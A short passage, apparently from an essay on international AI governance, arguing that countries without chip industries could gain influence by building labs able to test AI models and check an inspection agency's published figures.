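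Countries without chips might gain more influence from help with testing AI systems. Buchanan and Keohane's account of legitimacy relies on outside groups to collect and interpret information that an institution would rather leave scattered. Much of the expertise needed to judge an AI inspection report is now in the countries and companies being inspected. A laboratory in Nairobi or Jakarta that could examine a released model or check the agency's published figures would let its government challenge the council's decisions, even in years when the country had no seat.
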